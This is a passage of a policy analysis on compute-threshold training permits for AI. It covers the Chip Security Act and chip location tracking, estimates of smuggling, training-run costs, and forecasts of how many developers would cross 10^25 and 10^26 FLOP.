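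- Within two years, it must assess stronger mechanisms. It then has up to two more years to require them, and may decide not to.

The May 2025 version gave Commerce only 180 days for the first two tasks. If the Act became law in December 2026 with the committee's deadlines, basic tracking could arrive as late as December 2027 and stronger measures as late as December 2030. The text also allows Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, in effect a register, but does not require it.

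The Act would become law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Senate had already included it in its version. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose agreement the negotiators needed, approved adding it to the final package, Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg the next day. Her sources described the changes to the bill as minimal. The negotiators had not yet released the final text, and Congress had not passed the package.

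### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Act, arguing that its requirements were new, untested and possibly infeasible. The association had joined a letter in July 2025 calling for a full technical review before any legislation.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Act and used to design chips, gives a different account. According to Infobae, he said Nvidia's representatives readily agreed in technical discussions that the company could do it, but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not comment. This is a second-hand account from a supporter of the bill.

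Nvidia's own products are better evidence. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers can install to monitor their chips. The software estimates a chip's location from the communication delay with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the software so that the Commerce Department can audit where their chips are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the system covers more than 100,000 chips. That is probably 1 or 2% of the world's AI computing capacity, so the system works at some scale, though mostly with customers who have had no reason to cheat.

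The CSET study, published in September 2026, examined five kinds of tracking: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and electronic location methods such as GPS and delay measurement. Only physical inspections and delay measurements met all four of its criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The study also simulated more than 10 million combinations of assumptions about costs and smuggling, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay measurements. CSET recommends using delay measurements, backed up by a small number of inspections.

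Part of what the Act allows would not meet CSET's standards. Eastland describes the Act as permitting an "inventory monitoring mechanism", and inventory software was among the methods CSET found insufficiently secure.

The cost comparison applies less well to permits, because CSET counted how many diverted chips each method would find, whereas a permit agency wants to know about training. An inspector inside a data centre can look at the network and ask what the chips are running. A delay measurement provides neither kind of information, so inspections would be more useful to a permit agency than they were in the simulations.

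### Would tracking make chips less secure?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that a tracking feature gives attackers a new way to break into chips. American hospitals, banks and military agencies use the same chips, so a flaw in the feature could reveal where their computers are or let someone shut them down. The center cites the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while leaving the government a way to listen. A researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in it the following year, and only one commercial phone used it.

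Supporters of the Act reply that it requires neither a back door nor a way to disable chips. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, quotes a clause stating that nothing in the Act requires a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Delay measurements use security features that recent chips already have, and Dorsey notes that these measurements can confirm a chip's location without sending any of the customer's data.

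That answers the comparison with Clipper fairly well, because a chip that confirms its identity gives nobody access to what it is processing. The new software could still have ordinary bugs. A method that works through a software update also seems unlikely to need the extra components and power that the Center expects tracking to require.

Foreign customers may object to chip tracking even if the engineering is sound. China's internet regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible back doors, and some buyers might prefer chips from the Chinese company Huawei if they thought the US government was tracking American ones. Transformer judged Huawei to be far behind in quality and scale in 2025, which limited how many customers could switch.

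### How many chips have gone missing?

The scale of smuggling indicates how well the present system of licences and occasional checks works. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If they were all H100s, they would be enough for 14 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP, although they did not all go to one buyer.

Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled into China. US indictments and journalists have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum, and researchers have to guess the rest. The total would be twice the known amount if investigators had found half of all smuggling, and ten times that amount if they had found a tenth. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone. These would make up about 10% of China's computing capacity for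 AI training, or 40% on higher estimates.

Evidence from trade records covers much less. The American non-profit C4ADS identified $13.4 million of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. At a typical price of tens of thousands of dollars each, that is a few hundred chips. C4ADS also traced the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer that US authorities were already examining. Nvidia says the diversion found by authorities and the press is insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has.

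In November 2026, researchers at Unemployment Labs examined the published parameters of Chinese models for traces of the random numbers that training starts from, which depend on the type of chip. Six models from four companies matched Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which needs a licence for export to China. The group also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, and it was right every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. But the results don't show where the chips were, and the companies may have rented them lawfully in other countries. A permit agency could use the technique to check a developer's account of its hardware, but only after training and if the parameters were available.

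#### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, came under suspicion of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues recount reporting by The New York Times that Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, the department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. Megaspeed says it obeys export law and will cooperate with the authorities. No court has ruled on the allegations.

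If Megaspeed sent chips on to China, delay measurements might have detected the transfer. If the company kept them in its own data centres and let Chinese companies use them, the measurements would have shown every chip in the right place. The US government took about a year to restrict the company after the case reached the Justice Department. Better tracking would produce more leads, but officials would still have to act on them, and a training run can finish in three months.

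### What a permit agency would still be missing

The Chip Security Act would not apply to Fenwick's building if it were in the United States, because the Act covers only chips that are exported or that change hands abroad. Extending it to domestic chips would mostly be a legal matter, since the same chips are sold in the United States with the same security features. Congress would have to decide whether to monitor American companies' property for a reason other than smuggling, which would probably be more controversial than tracking exports.

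Even if tracking covered every chip, a chip's location would be weak evidence of training. Tech Policy Press notes that a chip in a Singapore server could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The agency would be as unsure how the chips in Fenwick's building were being used as a cloud provider is about a rented cluster. Chip tracking would give the agency a list of places to ask about, much as cloud reporting would give it a list of customers. Training spread over many small sites would be harder to detect with any of these tools.

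The list would be fairly short and consist mainly of established companies, since newcomers usually rent chips. Tracking would therefore add few obstacles for most newcomers.

Foster wants to go further than the Act, which would let officials find a diverted chip but not turn it off. He plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips and require each chip to verify its licence before going online. He had raised the idea by May 2025, when he told Reuters he wanted to keep chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls.

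Of these proposals, only Foster's would let the government stop a run in a private data centre without sending anyone there. But unlike a training permit, an operating licence would apply to the chip, so a company with a valid licence for a chatbot service could use the same chips to train a model. Foster's bill would also have to specify whether it covers chips in the United States and whether a licence limits what the owner may do with them.

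Some older proposals would come closer to a training permit. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which opposes them, describes two from a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. Under one, each licence would let a chip do a limited amount of processing before the owner had to renew it. If the limit were 10^21 FLOP, a B300 at 40% utilisation would use it up in about 13 days, and Fenwick would need eight licences per chip to finish its run. The agency could refuse a renewal partway through the run, but a company running a chatbot would need renewals just as often.

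RAND's other proposal would limit which chips can communicate with each other. With a limit of 1,000 B300s, for example, the largest group would take about three and a half years to perform 10^26 FLOP. The limit would hardly affect a chatbot service, which already divides its chips into small groups. The agency could unlock larger groups for developers with a training permit.

Neither design would affect the millions of chips already in use unless their makers could add it through an update. Both would also create remote control over chips, which critics of the Chip Security Act fear and supporters say the Act does not require. If the licensing system failed or an attacker took it over, chips could stop working, including those in hospitals and power grids.

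## How many would-be developers would a permit keep out today?

If cloud checks and chip tracking worked well enough that no newcomer could skip the application, a light permit at 10^26 FLOP would probably stop less than one would-be developer in its first year, and a strict permit would stop about three. Under a light permit, the agency quickly approves almost everyone who files the right documents. Under a strict permit, applicants wait for months and have to persuade officials that the model will be safe.

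Each figure is the middle of a wide range, because no country has run a permit system and nobody has counted the companies it would stop. The estimate depends on how many organisations could afford a training run, how likely each is to try one, how many the permit would deter, and how many applications would fail.

### Who is already above the thresholds

This count of would-be developers excludes organisations that have already trained a model above the threshold. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models that took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, from 12 developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, NVIDIA and Inflection in the United States, Mistral in France, ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai in China, and Aramco, the Saudi state oil company.

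The true number could be a little higher or lower. Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models. When a developer publishes few details, the group often estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. For models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An overestimate that large would put Aramco and Mistral below 10^25.

Only xAI is clearly above 10^26 FLOP. Its Grok-3, from February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26. The list puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, an estimate Epoch AI labels speculative. It puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, but the earlier estimate based on OpenAI's chips and training days gives at least 1.2 × 10^26. Google and Meta have no model on the list above 10^26, but they have far more chips than such a run needs. The estimate below treats all five companies as already above the threshold. If Google or Meta is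 still below it, the count of entrants is one or two too low, though a permit is unlikely to stop a company of that size.

Nobody outside the companies can update this count with confidence. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports limited data on closed models after early 2025, and Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, a 2025 model trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run. Most 2026 flagship models have no public compute estimate. The EU should have better information from the notices described on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, but it does not appear to have published a list. The Commission says only that "a handful of companies" develop such models.

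### What a run costs in late 2026

At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP, which takes 69 million H100-hours, costs about $139 million, and a run of 10^25 costs about $14 million. Two dollars was above H100 contract rents in late 2025, but rents have risen since. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the chip-market research firm SemiAnalysis, lists H100 contracts at $1.45 to $1.95 an hour in October 2025 and $2.10 to $2.70 in April 2026. The firm's index, which blends contract and on-demand prices, stands at $2.82. For the newer B200, *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, cites rents of $5.50 to $5.80 in August. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices on 1 October to $4.50 for the H100 and $9.50 for the B300.

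| Chip and price | Dollars per chip-hour | Run of 10^26 FLOP | Run of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, round figure | 2.00 | $139 million | $14 million |
| H100, contracts in April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | $146–188 million | $15–19 million |
| H100, SemiAnalysis index | 2.82 | $196 million | $20 million |
| B200, August 2026 | 5.50–5.80 | $170–179 million | $17–18 million |
| H100, Nebius on demand | 4.50 | $313 million | $31 million |
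| B300, Nebius on demand | 9.50 | $293 million | $29 million |

All the rows assume 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. The newer chips make the run only slightly cheaper, because the B200 does 2.25 times the work of an H100 but rents for about twice as much.

Other price trackers give different figures. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found H100 rents up 35% since January and B200 rents up 120%. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of only $1.60 in November for the group of chips that includes the H100, but that group also includes older and weaker chips such as the A100. The median is also based on posted offers, many of which would be useless to someone who needs 32,000 connected chips.

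A reasonable round estimate is therefore $200 million for a training run of 10^26 operations and $20 million for one of 10^25. Depending on utilisation alone, the larger figure could be anywhere from about $160 million to $260 million, and training in 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve it. The European Commission similarly estimates that a run of 10^25 costs tens of millions of dollars.

Denain and Wu found that the final training run accounts for 10 to 23% of a developer's spending on research computing, so a developer that does a $200 million run spends between $900 million and $2 billion on research computing in total. A team of 100 people at an assumed $500,000 each, which is modest for this field, adds $50 million a year, and training data adds more. The total is roughly $1 billion for a developer starting from nothing. A newcomer that copied the leaders' published methods and did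 very few experiments might manage on $300 million. At 10^25, the same reasoning gives roughly $70 million to $250 million.

### Money and chips exclude almost everyone first

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) counted at least 324 models probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, which costs about $200,000 at today's prices. Epoch's list from about the same time has 33 models above 10^25 and one or two above 10^26. Some of that drop is because developers have had less time to train models above the higher thresholds. But most organisations that train models use far less compute than would require a permit, even though no law limits them.

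A developer with enough money must still find chips. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026, and buyers who sign for three months or longer typically prepay 25%, or $50 million for a $200 million run. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the shortage to a rush for chips in which Anthropic, OpenAI and the "neolabs" (newly founded research companies with large investors) all raised money to buy computing. Anthropic agreed to rent a single xAI data centre, Colossus 1, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, nine times what a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs.

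Incumbents probably pay less as well. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that long contracts and cheaper chips from Amazon and Google brought Anthropic's price down to about $1.95 for an hour of H100-equivalent computing in 2024, when one-year rentals cost slightly over $2. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, which means it spent $200 million in less than two days on average.

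A newcomer with enough money can still get the computing capacity it needs. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, by Epoch AI's figures, but they rent much of it out. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most capacity used less than half of the roughly 16 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. The other half is 250 times what the run needs. Most of it is already used for product recommendations, smaller models and similar work, so the newcomer would have to outbid those users.

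*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) concludes from the same facts that regulation based on compute puts little burden on industry, since only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. That is a good argument that an agency would have few applications to review, but it is less reassuring about whether new developers could enter. A threshold fixed at 10^26 is no longer at the frontier, since Grok 4 used five times that much compute, and the companies a permit might stop are the ones just below the threshold.

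### Who is left

The remaining organisations have the money, or could raise it, and could plausibly hire the staff and get the chips. The ranges in this table are judgements. The named companies are examples supported by some evidence.

| Group | Examples | Candidates at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology firms | Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA | 2–4 |
| Well-funded new laboratories | Safe Superintelligence | 2–6 |
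| Chinese developers | ByteDance, Huawei, Z.ai, DeepSeek | 3–7 |
| State-backed projects and others | Aramco, Mistral | 1–3 |
| Total | | 8–20 |

Large technology firms are the easiest to classify. NVIDIA makes the chips used for training and has trained a model with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI does not know how much computing Microsoft and Amazon give their own model-building teams, but thinks it could be a lot. One of them may already have passed 10^26 FLOP without outsiders knowing.

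Supporters of open competition worry most about new laboratories, which are also the hardest to count. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have applied to developers that spent more than $100 million on training compute, whatever their revenue. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* explains that this would have covered companies that do large runs but have no revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence, the laboratory of the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever. A funding round shows how much money such a company has, but not how much it will spend on training. A laboratory with $2 billion could comfortably do a run of 10^26 operations, or spend five years on ideas that need much less compute. Established companies raise far more. Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, said this autumn that the company, which owns xAI, had secured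 $40 billion in debt for chips and data centres.

Chinese developers have the skill, and at least three of them have trained models above 10^25, but they have less money. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. MiniMax's yearly research computing budget of $141 million would not cover one run of 10^26 at today's prices. Chips are scarce too. In October, Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000* recorded a Beijing buyer offering 88,000 yuan a month for each H100 server. If a server holds the usual eight chips, that is about 15 yuan (a little over $2) per chip-hour, close to the American price. But the buyer wanted only 16 to 32 servers, or at most 256 chips. A developer would need about 125 orders of that size for a 10^26 run, and America's November export rule now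 makes it harder to rent the chips abroad.

A US permit law would mainly affect the first two groups, about 4 to 10 candidates. The full range of 8 to 20 would apply if all the main countries had the same rule. It does not account for companies that might move a training run to another country.

There are more would-be developers at 10^25, where a run costs about $20 million. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in August 2026 the EU's AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies that had not published summaries of their training data. That is a rough minimum for the number of companies that provide general-purpose models in Europe, since others had already complied. Some of these companies may already be above 10^25, and others could never afford a run that large. An estimate of 15 to 40 would-be developers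 seems reasonable, but the evidence is thin.

### Paperwork is cheap and waiting is expensive

A permit costs an applicant the work of applying, the time spent waiting, and the risk of getting nothing at the end.

The evidence on compliance costs is poor. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, took official estimates for changes to California's privacy law and for the reporting rule under Biden's AI order, then had three chatbots play compliance officers and estimate the hours. A version on the forum LessWrong, *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, reports that the chatbots' estimates were consistently much higher, and takes this as a sign that governments underestimate the cost. Rinehart's later article for AEI, *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, says instead that the chatbots were often close to the official figures and higher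 mainly on ongoing costs. On either account, the chatbots' estimates are weak evidence against the official ones, which may also be guesses.

One unverified chatbot output, *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, estimates that complying with an early version of New York's law would take 2,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At an assumed $200 an hour, the first year would cost $420,000 to $560,000.

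A permit would demand more than a transparency law does. Suppose it takes 20 people a full year at $300,000 each. That is roughly 15 times the chatbot's figure and comes to $6 million. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) compared the cost of complying with a draft of the AI Act with the total investment in each model. The same kind of comparison is useful here, with the price of the final training run as a simpler measure than total investment.

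| What the permit costs | Run of 10^26 ($200 million) | Run of 10^25 ($20 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork, at the chatbot's hours | $0.4–0.6 million (0.2–0.3%) | The same (2–3%) |
| Paperwork, 20 people for a year | $6 million (3%) | $6 million (30%) |
| 60-day wait, paying 100 staff | $8 million (4%) | $8 million (41%) |
| 60-day wait with the chips idle | $133 million (67%) | $13 million (67%) |

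For a training run of 10^26 operations, each day that the chips sit idle costs about $2.2 million, so the chatbot's first year of paperwork costs as much as leaving them idle for five or six hours. A developer can avoid most of the idle cost by renting the chips after approval, but rents may change during the wait. If they kept rising as the H100's did between January and October, a two-month wait would add about 7%, or $14 million. The developer would save money by waiting if rents fell.

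The table also shows why a low threshold is harder on newcomers than a high one. An application for a small run takes about as much legal work and staff time as one for a large run. A company planning a $20 million run might well decide that a $6 million application isn't worth the cost, while one planning a $200 million run would probably pay.

Refusal costs a company more than the fees because it has to spend heavily before it knows what to apply for. Suppose a newcomer has spent $250 million on experiments and staff, and the final training run would cost another $200 million. If no permit were required, the model would cost $450 million. If officials refuse 30% of applications, investors also pay for the preparation of refused models, and the average cost of each approved model rises to about $557 million, or 24% more. With a refusal rate of 2%, it rises by about 1%. These figures somewhat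 overstate the loss, since a refused company keeps its staff and what it has learned and may be able to apply again.

### Putting the numbers together

The number of entrants that a permit screens out is:

**N × p × (d + r(1 − d))**

N is the number of candidates that could pay for a training run and carry it out, and p is the chance that each would attempt one within a year if no permit were needed. Of those that would, a fraction d give up without applying. The remaining 1 − d apply, and a fraction r of these applicants fail. The formula has no term for delay, so r includes both refusals and projects that collapse while the agency is deciding.

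If there are, for illustration, 12 candidates and p = 0.5, six would attempt a run. Under a light permit with d = 0.05 and r = 0.02, 0.3 companies give up, 5.7 apply and about 0.1 fail, so the permit stops about 0.4. Under a strict permit with d = 0.3 and r = 0.3, 1.8 companies give up, 4.2 apply and about 1.3 fail, so the permit stops about 3.1.

The range for N comes from the table of candidates. Past training runs are only a weak guide to p. Of the 12 developers that had passed 10^25 by mid-2025, one to three had probably passed 10^26, which suggests a p of about 0.1 to 0.25. The figure should be higher now, because the leading developers use more compute and a laboratory needs at least 10^26 to compete with them. But some candidates will build on an open model, as Thomson Reuters did, or spend their money on methods that use less compute. A range of 0.2 to 0.6 allows for the increase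 and for these exceptions.

There is no record for d or r. The costs above suggest that a light permit would put off very few companies at 10^26 and rather more at 10^25. For a strict permit, any share from a tenth to a half seems defensible at 10^26. Refusals depend on the standard officials apply, above all on who has to prove what. The table gives each range, with a middle value in brackets.

| | 10^26, light | 10^26, strict | 10^25, light | 10^25, strict |
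|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates (N) | 8–20 (14) | 8–20 (14) | 15–40 (25) | 15–40 (25) |
| Chance of trying (p) | 0.2–0.6 (0.4) | 0.2–0.6 (0.4) | 0.2–0.6 (0.4) | 0.2–0.6 (0.4) |
| Put off (d) | 0.02–0.1 (0.05) | 0.1–0.5 (0.3) | 0.05–0.2 (0.1) | 0.2–0.7 (0.45) |
| Fail after applying (r) | 0–0.05 (0.02) | 0.1–0.5 (0.3) | 0–0.05 (0.02) | 0.1–0.5 (0.3) |
| **Screened out in a year** | **0–1.7 (0.4)** | **0.3–9 (2.9)** | **0.2–5.8 (1.2)** | **0.8–20 (6)** |

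The ends of the ranges in the last row are unlikely, because they occur only if every input is at its lowest or highest at once. If the permit applied only in the United States, the middle values at 10^26 would be about half as large, at 0.2 for a light permit and 1.4 for a strict one.

With only 14 candidates, a light permit at 10^26 would have about a two-in-three chance of stopping nobody in its first year, if the candidates decided independently. An agency could therefore run such a system for a while, see no harm to competition, and still have learned very little about the permit's effect. The candidates probably wouldn't decide independently, though, since one well-publicised refusal could put off several laboratories at once.

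### What the estimate depends on

The estimate depends most on how strict the permit is. At a threshold of 10^26, going from the light version to the strict one multiplies the middle estimate by about seven. Moving N across its range changes the result by a factor of 2.5, and moving p across its range changes it by a factor of three. Debating the burden of proof and the deadline is therefore more useful than debating whether there are 10 candidates or 18.

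Under a strict permit, d and r affect the number screened out equally, so swapping their values doesn't change it. Raising either from 0.1 to 0.5 while the other stays at 0.3 increases that number from about two to between three and four. The two are also linked, because a company's decision to apply depends partly on its chance of approval. If an agency lowered its refusal rate, some companies that would have given up would apply, so the number screened out would fall by more than the formula gives with d held fixed.

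The least known input is d, because companies that never apply usually leave no public record of their decision, and the ones that complain most about a permit may not be the ones that would have trained a model. After a year of operation, an agency could publish its refusals and withdrawals, and anyone could calculate r. Researchers can improve their estimates of N and p by following funding rounds, chip purchases and new models.

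A cluster of models just under the threshold, with far more reported runs of 9 × 10^25 FLOP than of 1.1 × 10^26, would be an indirect sign that some developers were shrinking their runs to avoid applying. Researchers could begin collecting comparison data now, since California already uses 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for lighter duties, which fewer companies should want to avoid. But estimates that are off by a factor of two can't distinguish those two runs, so the method would work only if developers reported their totals accurately, and companies trying to stay under the limit have the most reason to round down.

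## How many developers will need a permit as computing gets cheaper?

A permit threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP would probably cover 15 to 30 developers worldwide by the end of 2028, compared with about five today. The published forecasts count models, so this range is their totals divided by the number of models a developer typically trains.

More developers will need a permit over time because the threshold stays fixed while training runs grow. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Some of this growth comes from better chips, with a dollar buying about 49% more performance each year since 2023, but more comes from bigger budgets, as training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. A 10^26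 FLOP training run costing $200 million would take 0.4% of the 2026 budget.

The number of developers who need a permit can rise quickly even if no new company enters the field. Of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP, eight had trained a model with at least 2 × 10^25. If each developer's training compute grew fivefold a year, as the leaders' does, these eight would reach 10^26 within a year and the other four within a year and a half. Developers with smaller budgets will probably grow more slowly.

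### Two forecasts of the number of models

Both forecasts date from spring 2025 and rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models. A model counts as notable if it is expensive to train, widely used, highly cited, state of the art or historically important. The table gives each forecast's median totals.

| By the end of | Kumar and Manning, above 10^25 | Kumar and Manning, above 10^26 | Epoch AI, above 10^26 |
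|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 30 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | No figure |
| 2029 | No figure | No figure | 235 |

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning start with the world's total AI computing and divide it up. They assume the total grows about 4.1-fold a year, a compromise between another researcher's forecast of 3.4 and the 6.3 they found in data on past training. They allocate 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

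The forecast then divides total training compute among models by size. In past years, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the total, and models in the next tenfold band down used about 9%. The forecast adds models to each band until that band's compute is used up. Across 1,000 simulations, the 90% range for the end of 2028 was 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP and 103 to 306 above 10^25 FLOP.

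The range is wide partly because nobody knows what share of a year's training compute the largest run will use. Kumar and Manning vary this share from 5% to 50%. At most two developers could train a model of that size in a year if the share is 50%, and at most 20 if it is 5%.

Epoch AI first projects the size of the largest training run from developers' spending on the biggest computing cluster, the computation that money will buy and the length of the run. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, and the biggest cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. The number of notable models released each year grows by 18%, reaching 162 in 2030, and Epoch AI gives each one a size drawn from the historical pattern.

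If investment in the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion and few developers keep up, the forecast gives 61 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by 2030. If the largest cluster costs $1 trillion and many developers keep up, it gives 528. Epoch AI calls this high scenario plausible but unlikely, because it would require about 700 gigawatts of power for training alone, while Epoch expects all AI data centres to have about 100.

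#### Why the totals diverge

The forecasts are roughly similar for the leading models, with the first above 10^28 appearing in 2028 in both median cases, but they differ on how many smaller models follow. In Kumar and Manning's method, each band has a tenth of the compute of the one above it and models a tenth of the size, so every band holds about the same number of models. Each time the leaders' runs grow tenfold, one more band moves above a fixed threshold.

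Epoch AI expects only 11 of the 162 notable models in 2030 to be within a factor of ten of the largest run. Many of the other 151 will still be above 10^26 once the leaders are far beyond it. Kumar and Manning also reduce training's share of computing in 2027, when the totals begin to differ widely.

Epoch AI tested its method more rigorously than Kumar and Manning did. It predicted the number of new models in 2024 using only data through 2022, and missed by five on average across four thresholds. When it used only data through 2019, it missed by 8.5. The test extended the trend in training compute but left out the investment projections. Kumar and Manning's ranges contained every count from 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted their method to data from those same years.

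Both forecasts leave out some models that a permit law might cover. Only 156 of the 324 models that Epoch AI had counted above 10^23 were notable. The undercount at 10^26 should be small now but grow as models that large become common. Epoch AI also counts a model and later versions refined from it as one model, and Kumar and Manning leave out companies that modify other developers' models. The forecasts could also be too high, because both include models from countries where a given law would not apply, and neither allows for developers who shrink or cancel training runs because of the law.

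#### What happened next

Two to four publicly known models had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2025. That is below both median forecasts, though the low end of Kumar and Manning's range for that date was three. Part of the gap may be models whose size outsiders don't know. No count for 2026 is reliable enough to compare with the forecasts of 24 and 30.

The 10^25 forecast looks more accurate. Epoch AI had found 33 models above that threshold by mid-2025, and its *Data on AI Models* shows roughly two new ones a month during 2024. At that pace, the total would have reached 45 by the end of 2025, which is Kumar and Manning's median forecast.

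The largest runs are harder to reconcile with the forecasts. At fivefold annual growth, the largest run should have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 operations a year after Grok 4, but Grok 4 is still the largest publicly known. Transformer reports the argument that even the richest companies ran out of chips, and cites an estimate that a run of 10^27 needs at least 200,000 of them. A pause among the leaders would have less effect on the number of runs above 10^26, since a run of that size takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. In Epoch AI's forecast, the number of models above 10^26 in 2030 depends much more on how many models developers release than on how many are near the frontier.

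### From models to developers

The developers on Epoch AI's list averaged about three models each above 10^25. OpenAI had eight, Google six and Anthropic five, while four developers had only one. The average should rise, because the forecasts count models cumulatively and the leaders release new ones every year. The table therefore uses a range of two to six models per developer.

| Forecast | Models | Developers, at six models each | At three each | At two each |
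|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26, end of 2026 (Kumar and Manning) | 24 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Above 10^26, end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning) | 81 | 14 | 27 | 41 |
| Above 10^25, end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning) | 165 | 28 | 55 | 83 |
| Above 10^26, start of 2030 (Epoch AI) | 235 | 39 | 78 | 118 |

The lower estimates for the 10^26 threshold are more plausible for the end of 2028. If each of today's roughly 14 candidates has a 40% chance of trying in any year, about nine will have tried after two years. Adding the five developers already above the threshold gives 14, which matches the estimate that assumes six models each. Falling prices should add some candidates, so 27 is possible, but 41 would require far more organisations with enough money and staff than there seem to be now.

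These are worldwide totals. According to Epoch AI, US developers made over half of known large models and Chinese developers made about a quarter. A US permit law might therefore cover 8 to 15 developers by the end of 2028.

### What a run will cost in 2030

If the price of computing fell by 30% a year, a run of 10^26 FLOP that costs $139 million at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $97 million after one year, $68 million after two and $33 million after four.

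At Epoch AI's current, slightly faster rate, a dollar buys 49% more computation each year. The price therefore falls by about a third a year, and the run would cost $28 million after four years. The table also shows costs starting from $200 million, a more realistic price in late 2026.

| Assumption | Cost after four years, from $139 million | From $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Price falls 30% a year | $33 million | $48 million |
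| A dollar buys 49% more each year | $28 million | $41 million |
| Low end of Epoch AI's range, 36% | $41 million | $58 million |
| High end of Epoch AI's range, 66% | $18 million | $26 million |
| Price stays the same | $139 million | $200 million |

The last row is included because renters have not benefited from the trend this year. Epoch AI measures what buyers pay for chips, not what cloud companies charge to rent them. Even for buyers, performance per dollar improves in bursts. It rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

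Computing can also get more expensive when chips are scarce. The price of renting an H200 rose 160% between January and October 2026, and even the six-year-old A100 became more expensive to rent, according to Andreessen Horowitz figures reported by Asianet Newsable. Newcomers mostly rent their chips, so they are exposed to such increases.

Projections based on a smooth trend can be far off. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024) estimated that a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $155 million in 2024 and $30 million in 2029, because the computation a dollar buys was doubling every 2.1 years. That trend implies a cost of $60 million to $80 million in 2026, in 2022 dollars, which is less than half of what a renter would pay now. Scharre expected that only a small number of organisations could afford such a run during the 2020s. He may prove right, but partly because computing stayed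 more expensive than he projected.

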